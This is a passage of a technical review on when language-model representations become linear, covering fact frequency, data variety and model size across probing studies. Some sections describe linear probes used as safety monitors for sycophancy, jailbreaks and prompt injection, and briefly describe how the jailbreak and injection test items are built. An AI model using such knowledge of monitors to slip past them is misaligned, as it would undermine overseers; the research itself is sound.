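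Comparing OLMo checkpoints is better controlled, because the model and training recipe stay the same. Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to two trillion tokens. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after about 2% of training, relations that had passed the frequency threshold were very likely to have high causality. How many times the model had encountered a fact thus predicted linearity better than the stage of training did. To reach OLMo-7B's threshold by the 41-billion-token checkpoint, a relation's subject–object pairs had to co-occur about 49 times per billion tokens on average.

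Linearity also came before accuracy in some relations. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65%, but the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly when given five examples. This gap closed later. In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the model instead memorised facts first and formed a linear direction for truth much later. The two results don't conflict, because a map from foods to countries is different from a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but they show that linear representations don't always appear late.

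The threshold isn't a strict requirement, because some rarer relations also became linear. A model also doesn't need a linear map to know a relation. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but the causality of this relation was only 44%. The relation's subjects and objects co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole corpus.

### Recovering frequency from linearity

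If frequent facts are more linear, frequency should be predictable from linearity. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate frequency for relations it hadn't seen in training. When its inputs included faithfulness and causality, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for about 70% of objects in OLMo-7B. When its only inputs were the language model's accuracy and probability for the correct answer, it did little better than predicting the average.

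Some of this carried over to another model trained on different data. The table shows the share of correct estimates when the forest learned from one model and predicted frequencies in the other model's training data.

| What the forest estimated | With linearity scores | With probability and accuracy only | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, tested on GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects, tested on OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
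| Subject–object pairs, tested on GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject–object pairs, tested on OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Estimates for pairs were correct more often than estimates for single objects, but most pair counts are close to the average, so simply guessing the average also does well. The forest with linearity scores improved on that guess by 34 and 8 percentage points for objects, but by only 19 and 1 for pairs. The small gain for pairs is surprising, since pair frequency had the strongest correlation with linearity across relations. Individual estimates can also be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the forest estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's mother.

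### Other explanations for the correlation

None of these results shows that frequency causes linearity, because nobody changed how often a fact appeared and retrained the model. Frequent facts also tend to involve more famous subjects than rare ones do, and they probably appear in a greater variety of sentences.

The link with frequency was weaker in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and 0.14 with subject frequency. The study isn't an exact replication, since it measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted co-occurrences within whole documents and used a partly different set of relations. Still, the stronger correlation with object frequency than with co-occurrence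 fits the random forest's larger gain for objects.

Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor that doesn't use the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap, and used averaged Jacobians to find which words the subject's hidden state would promote. They then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked among those words, and this rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that how linear a relation is depends on how readily the subject evokes the answer, whatever the relation. Frequency could be one reason a subject evokes an answer, so the two explanations are compatible.

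The number of possible answers has a separate effect on faithfulness. Relations with few answers, such as the continent of a landmark, were more faithful than this predictor implied. Relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer, such as a person's father or mother, were less faithful than it implied, at only 0.07. A company's chief executive is a rare fact with a different answer for almost every company, so we can't tell which of the two properties caused that relation to fail.

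Scoring adds further noise because faithfulness and causality both check only the first token of an answer. In the relation linking people to their universities, the model's answer for 54 of the 91 people was "University", as in "University of Chicago". Two relations about American presidents at first had perfect faithfulness because the model and the linear map both predicted a blank space before the year.

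A comparison within one relation avoids some of these problems. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries where the capital is not the largest city and the model knew both. The linear map gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of 13 additional countries that are rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris. This result is consistent with rarity weakening linearity, but the sample is small. If the two groups didn't really differ, the original nine would still lead by at least this much about one time in twelve by chance.

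### Quantity and variety in controlled experiments

A fact that appears more often in a corpus usually appears in more contexts too, so counts can't separate quantity from variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated them in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by using artificial images. Each image has two labelled concepts, such as the colour and the identity of a handwritten digit, and each concept has n possible values. There are n² possible combinations, but each value appears in only k of them in the training set. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, the network sees eight of the 16 combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image networks from scratch to identify the value of both concepts, then tested them on the missing combinations.

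Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. With three values per concept and k = 1, quadrupling the training set still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80% below accuracy on seen ones. When k = 1, each colour appears with only one digit, so a network that looked only at colour would name every training digit correctly, and no number of additional images of this kind could teach it to tell digit from colour. We can therefore infer little from this experiment about how far more images can make up for less variety in less extreme cases.

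More combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues also measured how close the networks came to a fully additive representation, in which the hidden state for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Their measure, R², is the share of the variation in hidden states that such a sum explains. They found roughly three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a linear probe trained on all combinations | R² | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
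|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | low | chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | rising | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | about 100% | above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the linear probe is already perfect, but the network still makes many mistakes on new combinations. In the invented example of geography and medicine, the pooled probe was also perfect, although the directions differed between contexts. The amount of variety in the training data that makes a concept readable can therefore differ from the amount that makes its direction consistent, and a study that only measures readability would miss most of the change.

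An additive representation has no interaction part, so R² is related to the cosine from the solvable models. Take two yes-or-no concepts with equally strong signals, and let ν again be the ratio of interaction to signal. If hidden states differ only between combinations, then

R² = 2 / (2 + ν)

At R² = 0.8, ν is 0.5, which gives a cosine of only 0.33 if signal and interaction are perpendicular. In the experiments, other variation between images, such as position, also lowers R², so the true cosine would be higher. But an R² of 0.8 alone doesn't guarantee closely aligned directions.

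In an additive representation, the vectors for a few combinations determine the vectors for all the others. For example, the vector for a blue circle equals blue square plus red circle minus red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly additive and the concept vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per concept value are enough for a linear classifier to identify every unseen combination. They used this to test large pretrained image models, including CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They estimated a vector for each concept value from two combinations and tried to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model was more than 90% accurate for at least one concept, but no model was reliable for all concepts. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes.

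These models learned from far more images than the small networks, but large collections also leave out many combinations. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of a noun with an adjective never occur. For example, "melted cheese" is common, unlike "melted apple".

### When additive, perpendicular parts are necessary

In the controlled experiments, linear structure and success on new combinations appeared together. The follow-up by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proves that under strict conditions, success on new combinations requires linear structure. The proof applies to linear classifiers trained on the hidden states of a fixed network. It assumes that each classifier is right about every combination, including combinations left out of its training,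 and that classifiers trained on different permitted sets of examples assign exactly the same probabilities. It also assumes that every concept has two values and that the classifiers learn by gradient descent with the usual error function.

Suppose the concepts are colour and shape, and the training set contains any three of the four combinations. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between squares and circles. If the probabilities are to be the same whichever combination is missing, all training points must lie equally far from this boundary, so changing the colour can't alter the score for shape. Each concept therefore adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state. The shape classifier's weights point along the line from circle to square, and since colour doesn't affect the shape score, the colour vector must be perpendicular to that line. Conversely, additive,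 perpendicular parts are sufficient for this kind of generalisation.

Identical probabilities are an ideal that no real model meets, as Uselis and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't show that training leads to this structure. A second result has the clearest implication for model size. Linear classifiers can identify every combination of m concepts only if the hidden state has at least m dimensions. For the smallest Qwen2.5, which has a width of 896, the limit is therefore 896 concepts. A wider model has a higher limit, but the proof doesn't show that it will use the extra dimensions.

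Pretrained image models have this structure only partially. Across models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. This version of R² ignores dimensions irrelevant to the concepts and weights the rest equally, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier 0.8. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, so training brought them closer to perpendicular. Models with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations.

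The R² scores were similar across models, which gives no sign of a strong effect of size. But the models also differ in their training data and objectives, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect.

### Longer training as a source of examples

If the number of times a model encounters a fact determines when its representation of that fact becomes linear, longer training matters mainly because it adds encounters. A relation whose pairs co-occur r times per billion tokens reaches a threshold of N encounters after N / r billion tokens. The table applies this formula to Merullo and colleagues' thresholds for the two OLMo models. The last row uses the rate for stars and their constellations, about 21 co-occurrences in two trillion tokens.

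| Co-occurrences per billion tokens | Tokens needed, OLMo-7B | Tokens needed, OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 billion | 44 billion |
| 10 | 200 billion | 445 billion |
| 1 | 2 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| 0.0105 | 190 trillion | 424 trillion |

For a relation near the middle of the table, longer training is a reasonable proxy for more examples and can move the relation past the threshold. Relations in the first row pass it so early that later checkpoints should show little change. The constellation relation would need a run nearly a hundred times as long as OLMo-7B's to reach the threshold, and a developer could get the same number of examples far more easily by adding text about astronomy.

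Average linearity across many concepts can rise throughout training even if each concept changes only briefly, because concepts pass the threshold at different times. To distinguish this from a general improvement in linearity, a study of checkpoints would have to follow individual concepts and count how often each had appeared in the training data.

Longer training is a less reliable sign that a model has seen a concept in more combinations. More text from the same sources mostly repeats common combinations and adds rare ones slowly, and a second pass through the same text adds none. If language models behave like the image networks, a second pass could make a concept easier to read out in its usual contexts without making its direction more consistent across new contexts.

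## Comparing model sizes: how well linear probes read a concept

Most of the evidence about model size concerns how well linear probes can read a concept. Researchers train the same kind of probe on models of several sizes and compare the scores, which usually rise with size. However, a representation can become easier to read without becoming more linear.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made an early comparison of linear probes across model sizes. They gave models a name, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from the hidden state of the name's last token. They used six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. Three cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. The others cover the death years of historical figures, the release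 dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe explains on names it wasn't trained on. The first number in each cell is for the linear probe and the second is for an MLP with 256 units. Both were trained on a layer 60% of the way through the model.

| Dataset | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
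|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

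The linear score rises with size on every dataset, from an average of 0.67 at 7B to 0.77 at 70B. The nonlinear gap shows no such trend. On average, the MLP scores 0.02 below the linear probe at 7B, 0.01 above it at 13B and 0.01 below it at 70B. The probes therefore read places and dates better in the larger models, but these concepts are about as linear in the smallest model as in the larger ones.

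Much of the improvement could come from larger models having stored more facts. The New York dataset consists largely of obscure places such as individual schools and bridges, and the linear score there rises by more than half. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested six of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores again rose with size but were much lower than those of the Llama-2 models. The largest Pythia model is almost as big as the smallest Llama-2 model, so parameter count can't explain the difference between those two. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the difference comes from the amount of training text, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and two trillion for Llama-2.

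A probe's good score doesn't prove that the model represents location itself. If the hidden state had a separate direction for each country, a probe could learn to place every name at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each name, they measured the share of other names that the probe placed closer to that name's true location than the name itself, so 0.5 is chance and lower is better. For countries left out of training, this error barely changed with model size, from 0.170 at 7B to 0.164 at 70B. It was 0.071 at both sizes when the training data included the country. The error fell more for dates, from 0.264 at 7B to 0.200 at 70B for headlines from a year left out of training.

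### A case where nonlinear probes did better

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) predicted the coordinates of cities from the hidden states of two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Here, by contrast, nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. This could mean that small models store location less linearly than large ones do.

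However, the two studies used different methods. Gurnee and Tegmark read the last token of the name, while Chen and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt about the city's latitude and longitude. Chen and colleagues also trained the probes in this comparison to minimise distance on the globe instead of squared error in degrees. Neither study varied the method and the model separately.

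The choice of coordinates may also contribute to the gap. Suppose a model represented a city's three-dimensional position along three directions. Latitude and longitude are nonlinear functions of that position, so an MLP could compute them more accurately than a linear probe could. The apparent nonlinearity would then come from the choice of label, as it did with "black" and "white" in Othello. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, the MLP does slightly better than the linear probe on world places at all three model sizes and worse on New York City, where the Earth's curvature is negligible. This is consistent with the explanation but is weak evidence for it.

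An MLP can also gain accuracy by memorising. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied Hewitt and Liang's random-label control to 25 models, from the 110-million-parameter BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, and its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". MLPs were slightly more accurate than linear probes on base forms, but their advantage was larger on random labels, so their selectivity was lower. Their selectivity was also lower on average for grammatical form. Chen and colleagues addressed possible overfitting with an intervention instead of a random-label control.

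That intervention used the probe to change GPT-Neo's hidden states before the model was asked to name the city's country. Moving the states away from the city's true location reduced accuracy to almost zero, while moving them towards it raised accuracy by only about 0.002. GPT-Neo therefore seems to use some of the information the probe reads, although a large enough change may also damage the hidden state in other ways.

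### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Three sizes of Llama-2 are too few to establish how well linear probes read a concept as model size changes. Wu and Wei tested 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained two types of probe on six tasks, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labelled examples, and repeated each combination three times.

They built their own datasets because the public ones were too easy. They could test 14 public safety datasets with a classifier that saw only which words and word pairs occurred, and it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels, which leaves little room for improvement with more data or a larger model.

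The new datasets consist of minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. In the truth and sycophancy tasks, only the stated fact changes. The policy task shows the same content with two rules, one of which the content breaks. The general harm task pairs each harmful request with a harmless one. For example, a question about printing passable banknotes at home becomes one about printing stage money. The jailbreak task puts these requests inside text designed to make a model comply, or encodes them. The prompt-injection task puts the request in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

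The simpler probe is an ordinary linear probe that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. The other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token. It scores each token with a weighted sum, which is linear, and then smooths the scores along the text. The last step, taking the highest smoothed score, isn't linear.

### The size law

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on truth falls from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. Wu and Wei describe the decline with a power law,

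E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Taking logarithms gives

ln E = ln A − α · ln N

so a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and α is the steepness of the line. The two endpoints alone give a rough estimate:

α ≈ (ln 0.18 − ln 0.056) / (ln 72.71 − ln 0.49) ≈ 1.17 / 5.00 ≈ 0.23

Wu and Wei's fit to all seven models gives α = 0.22 and A = 0.15, where A is the predicted error at one billion parameters. Every model's error is within 0.012 of the fitted line. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, so halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large.

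The other four families also follow power laws, but with different slopes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted lines.

| Family | Models tested | Error after doubling the size | Growth needed to halve the error | Error at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 (0.8B to 9B) | × 0.76 | 5.5 times | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 (E2B to 31B) | × 0.79 | 8 times | 0.072 |
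| Qwen2.5 | 7 (0.5B to 72B) | × 0.86 | 25 times | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 (7B and 32B) | × 0.89 | 54 times | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 (3B to 14B) | × 0.93 | about 800 times | 0.086 |

The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because they rest on two or three models of fairly similar size. Wu and Wei showed how much such estimates can vary by fitting the law to neighbouring models within Qwen2.5. Pairs of neighbours gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, and the negative value means that the larger model in one pair had the higher error. Sets of three gave 0.10 to 0.28. The estimates became stable only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. A study of two or three sizes can therefore easily misjudge the strength of the trend, and if it has only two it can also get the direction wrong.

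Differences between model families can outweigh large differences in size. At eight billion parameters, the line for Qwen3.5 gives an error of 0.057, about the same as the measured error of the 72-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5, an older family by the same developer. Wu and Wei also found that error fell during pretraining, so the amount of training may explain part of the gap, but they did not test the cause of the gap.

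Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can be given as either total or active parameters. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters in total and three billion active ones. With the last-token probe, its error on truth was 0.044. The line for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.028 at the total count and 0.089 at the active count. Gemma-4 26B-A4B had an error of 0.071, compared with predictions of 0.056 at the total count and 0.131 at the active count. By these lines, truth is as readable in the two models as in ordinary models with about 13 and 15 billion parameters, which on a logarithmic scale is closer to their total counts than to their active counts. Wu and Wei tested three more mixture-of-experts models, but the study includes no ordinary models from the same families for comparison.

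### The label law

The size law describes a probe with plenty of training data. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between chance, 0.5, and the lowest error the model allows, E(N). For CC++, Wu and Wei write this as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · D₀ / (D + D₀)

where D is the number of labels. With no labels the fraction is 1, so the error is 0.5. When D equals D₀ the fraction is one half, so D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe half-way from chance to its lowest error. They approximate this half-way point by D₀ = B/√N, with B = 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5.

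For the 7B model, the lowest error is about 0.095 and the half-way point calculated from the formula is about 1,200 labels. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 1,200 / 11,200, or about 0.11, so the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or about 0.14.

| Qwen2.5 model | Half-way point fitted to each model, CC++ | Half-way point from 3,400/√N | Half-way point fitted to each model, last-token probe |
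|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,700 | 395 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,900 | 127 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,200 | 99 |
| 14B | 846 | 880 | 65 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 590 | 63 |
| 72B | 243 | 400 | 15 |

For CC++, the half-way point falls from about 8,200 labels to about 240, though it doesn't fall at every step. The square-root formula is sometimes wrong by a factor of two, and the square root is specific to this fit. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary, they got values between 0.11 and 0.64 for CC++ on truth in the five families. The last-token probe improves more gradually with additional labels, so its version of the law needs one more constant.

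### Other concepts

The errors of the CC++ probe and the last-token probe both fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family. The rate of decline depended on the concept. On Qwen2.5, α for CC++ was 0.41 for general harm and sycophancy, 0.22 for truth, 0.21 for jailbreaks, 0.19 for prompt injection and 0.16 for policy violations. Doubling the model's size therefore removes about a quarter of the error on general harm but only about a tenth on policy violations.

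Linear probes improve much more slowly with model size at reading how difficult a problem is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. They fitted the same kind of power law to 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. When the difficulty ratings came from human results, α was 0.066 for programming problems and 0.045 for competition mathematics. It was only 0.020 for school mathematics problems rated by how often language models solved them. These exponents aren't directly comparable with Wu and Wei's, because the error measure is different. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, size explained only 40% of the variation between models for competition mathematics and 12% for school mathematics. The 60 models include several families and many specialised versions, which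 probably adds to the scatter.

Lugoloobi and Russell trained and tested their probes on only 500 labelled problems per dataset. According to the label law, with so few examples a probe on a small model can still be far from its lowest possible error, while a probe on a large model is closer to its own. In a study with few labels, probes can therefore do better on larger models both because these models allow a lower error and because their probes need fewer labels to approach it.

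For some concepts, probe accuracy shows a threshold in model size or no trend. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a binding, a link between items that the prompt itself establishes. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probes did little better than chance. In every Pythia model from one billion parameters up, accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71. These scores are far from perfect, so a ceiling on the measure can't explain why accuracy stopped improving. But the probes read a fixed middle layer, and another layer might have given a different pattern.

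*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) tested six models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size in how well linear probes read mathematical misconceptions. Macro-F1 (performance averaged over all classes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.371 for the smallest model, 0.330 for a 7.6B model and 0.389 for the largest. For a simpler label, whether an answer was correct, it rose from 0.575 to 0.706. The three largest models ran with their weights compressed to four bits, which may have hidden an effect of size.

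*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the steepest rise in probe accuracy with model size. It tested six properties, including whether a model treats its situation as a test and how risky it considers the situation. Average probe accuracy was 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 at 14 billion and about 1.00 at 30 billion. The paper describes a threshold near ten billion parameters, but it tested only five models, and one with a different architecture reached just 0.74 at a comparable size. Because accuracy cannot exceed 1, a smooth fall in error can also look like a threshold or a plateau.

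### Whether the format changes

If larger models stored concepts more linearly, nonlinear probes should have an advantage on small models and lose it as size increases. Wu and Wei's MLP results show no sign of this for truth. In addition to the 256-unit MLP, they tried MLPs with 16 and 64 units, which changed AUROC by an average of −0.003 and −0.004 with a million labels. The spread was again about 0.01 across the 13 models, which come from Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.

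The linear probe's own AUROC on Qwen2.5 rises much more, from about 0.74 on the smallest model to about 0.94 on the largest. If an MLP could recover most of this difference from the smallest model's hidden states, it would outperform the linear probe there by well over 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with a spread of 0.01. Truth thus became easier to read as model size increased, but these results give no evidence that its format became more linear.

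This test covers only truth, at one token and one layer, and Wu and Wei don't report the averages separately by size. A small MLP could also miss a more complicated nonlinear format. *PoolBench* (2026) extends the comparison to many other concepts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. MLPs also scored close to chance on the concepts that were hard for linear probes, which were mostly syntactic. The linear probes' failures on these concepts therefore aren't evidence of information that an MLP could easily read. The three models are similar in size, so the result can't show a trend with size.

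The last token does contain more information about the concept in larger models. With a million labels, CC++, which combines layers and tokens, beats the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest, where a single hidden state is nearly enough. A researcher who used only the last-token probe would therefore overestimate how much easier it becomes to read the concept from the whole model as size increases.

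### Knowledge, width and signal

Greater knowledge must explain some of the improvement on truth, and the mixture-of-experts results fit this, because a model can store facts in parameters that it rarely uses. But knowledge of obscure facts can't explain the similar or steeper improvement on other tasks. It takes little factual recall to recognise that a request for banknotes is harmful and a request for stage money is not, and α is 0.41 on that task. Larger models may still understand such requests better, which would also give the probe more information to read.

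Sycophancy seems to offer a cleaner test. Probe error on sycophancy falls faster with model size than probe error on truth, even with the filter for facts that the smallest model knows. But passing the filter is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears. A model that knew nothing and answered "yes" at random 85% of the time would accept the true statement and reject the false one with probability 0.85 × 0.15, so it would pass about one pair in eight, the same share as the real model.

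Width is another possible explanation. Wu and Wei compared how well different measures of size predict the error of a model left out of the fit. For CC++ across all six tasks, predictions from parameter count and from width were both typically off by about 24%, compared with 34% for the number of layers. On truth alone, predictions from width were off by about 17%, and those from parameter count by about 21%. Width and parameter count grow together in most model families, so this comparison can't separate them well.

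Qwen2.5's 14B and 32B models allow a more direct check because they have the same width. For each task, the table gives the number of labels CC++ needed to reach the lowest of Wu and Wei's target errors that the 32B model achieved.

| Task | Target error | Labels needed, 14B | Labels needed, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.05 | 5,500 | 2,300 |
| Sycophancy | 0.05 | 20,000 | 2,700 |
| Truth | 0.10 | 17,000 | 9,900 |
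| Policy violation | 0.10 | 150,000 | 110,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.05 | not reached with a million | 530,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.10 | 96,000 | 29,000 |

The 32B model needed fewer labels than the 14B model on every task, so readability can improve without wider hidden states. However, the 32B model also has 16 more layers for CC++ to read. For easier error targets on truth, the 32B model needed more labels. Reaching an error of 0.15 took 6,800 labels on the 32B model and 3,700 on the 14B model.

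Wu and Wei ran no random-label control, so they can't tell how much a probe's ability to memorise grows with width. Memorising individual facts is an unlikely explanation for the truth results, because the test relations never appear in training. The label law is also evidence against memorisation. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the number of weights in the last-token probe increases ninefold, while its half-way point falls from 1,788 labels to 15. A classifier with more weights normally needs more data. A probe with thousands of weights can learn from so few examples only if the difference between true and false statements is prominent in the hidden states.

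A stronger signal would explain both the lower error and the smaller number of labels. If the probe's scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.82 means their averages are 1.3 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.944 means they are 2.2 apart. By this measure, the separation grows by about 70% as the model becomes almost 150 times larger. Some of this growth may occur because the truth directions of different relations agree more closely.

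## Does one direction serve more contexts in larger models?

A transfer test can show whether truth directions from different contexts agree more closely in larger models. A researcher fits a direction on one kind of statement, such as statements about where cities are, and applies it unchanged to another, such as statements about what Spanish words mean in translation.

An AUROC near 0.5 on the second kind means the direction separates true from false statements there about as well as chance. It can fall towards 0 if the two kinds have opposite directions, because the probe then gives false statements the higher scores.

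AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a probe's threshold transfers between datasets. Studies that report accuracy can largely remove the effect of the threshold by first subtracting each dataset's average hidden state. A deployed monitor needs a threshold that works on unfamiliar text, so its task is harder than the one tested in these experiments.

In the solvable models, the cosine between two directions determines how well a probe transfers. The ordinary cosine is a rougher guide in real models, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found with Llama-3.3-70B. Each hidden state in this model has 8,192 entries, but in their data the states varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ along the remaining directions, which lowers their cosine, and still give almost the same scores.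 Ying and colleagues therefore used a weighted version,

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines from models of different widths are therefore hard to compare, and transfer scores are better evidence about size.

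### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

The claim that larger models have a more general direction for truth comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. In the first version, they tested only models with 13 billion parameters, so they couldn't compare sizes. In the version presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, they tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that linear representations of truth emerge with scale.

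Marks and Tegmark wrote short statements that the models were very likely to understand. Each dataset follows one template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Other datasets translate Spanish words, insert "not", or replace "larger" with "smaller". Marks and Tegmark swapped hidden states between true and false versions of a statement and measured how much the model's true-or-false answer changed, to find where the model represents truth. Swaps at the end of the statement had a large effect, so they used the hidden state at the full stop. In the 70B model, this position mattered for cities but not for Spanish words, so it may not suit every model size equally well.

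They then plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which the states varied most. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by wording, for example by whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, true comparisons of both kinds separated from false ones along a common direction.

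Probes also transferred better on average in the larger models, but results for individual pairs of datasets were more mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the published scores with a baseline. A probe trained on "larger than" classified only 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. The probe no longer reversed the labels in the 70B model, but it was hardly better than guessing, even though the plot shows a common direction. The plot shows the directions in which hidden states vary most, and a probe trained on one comparison can rely on other directions. Probes trained on both comparisons classified Spanish translations with 97% accuracy at both sizes, so there was almost no room for improvement beyond 13 billion parameters.

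Garg's baseline classifier saw only the letters and words of each statement. It reached 97 to 99% accuracy within the two number datasets, so a probe's success there is weak evidence of a direction for truth. But when Garg trained the baseline on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy was only 49%, so wording can't explain why the probes transferred.

The probability of the text can't explain it either. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets in which true statements tend to be unlikely.

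They also tested whether truth directions taken from statements about cities or numbers have a causal effect on Spanish statements. They shifted the model's hidden states along each direction and scored the change in its true-or-false output. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the output for a false statement became like that for a true one, or the reverse. For directions fitted by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, the average score over four training sets rose from 0.24 in the 13B model to 0.79 in the 70B model. For directions computed by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones, it rose only from 0.72 to 0.83, and with affirmative city statements alone the score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Much of the apparent benefit of size therefore depends on how researchers extract the direction.

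### What "more abstract" means

Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones represent more abstract concepts that very different statements share. They place features such as close association, which links "Beijing" with "China", between these extremes. Close association goes with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones. For example, "Beijing is not in China" contains a close association but is false.

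The solvable models of signal and interaction make this idea precise. Let s be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The signal is truth, s, and the interaction is association, s × c. For number comparisons, s × c indicates whether the first number is larger. As the ratio of interaction to signal, ν, falls, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements go from opposed to perpendicular to aligned. A model therefore becomes more abstract in this sense when its representation of truth grows relative to that of association.

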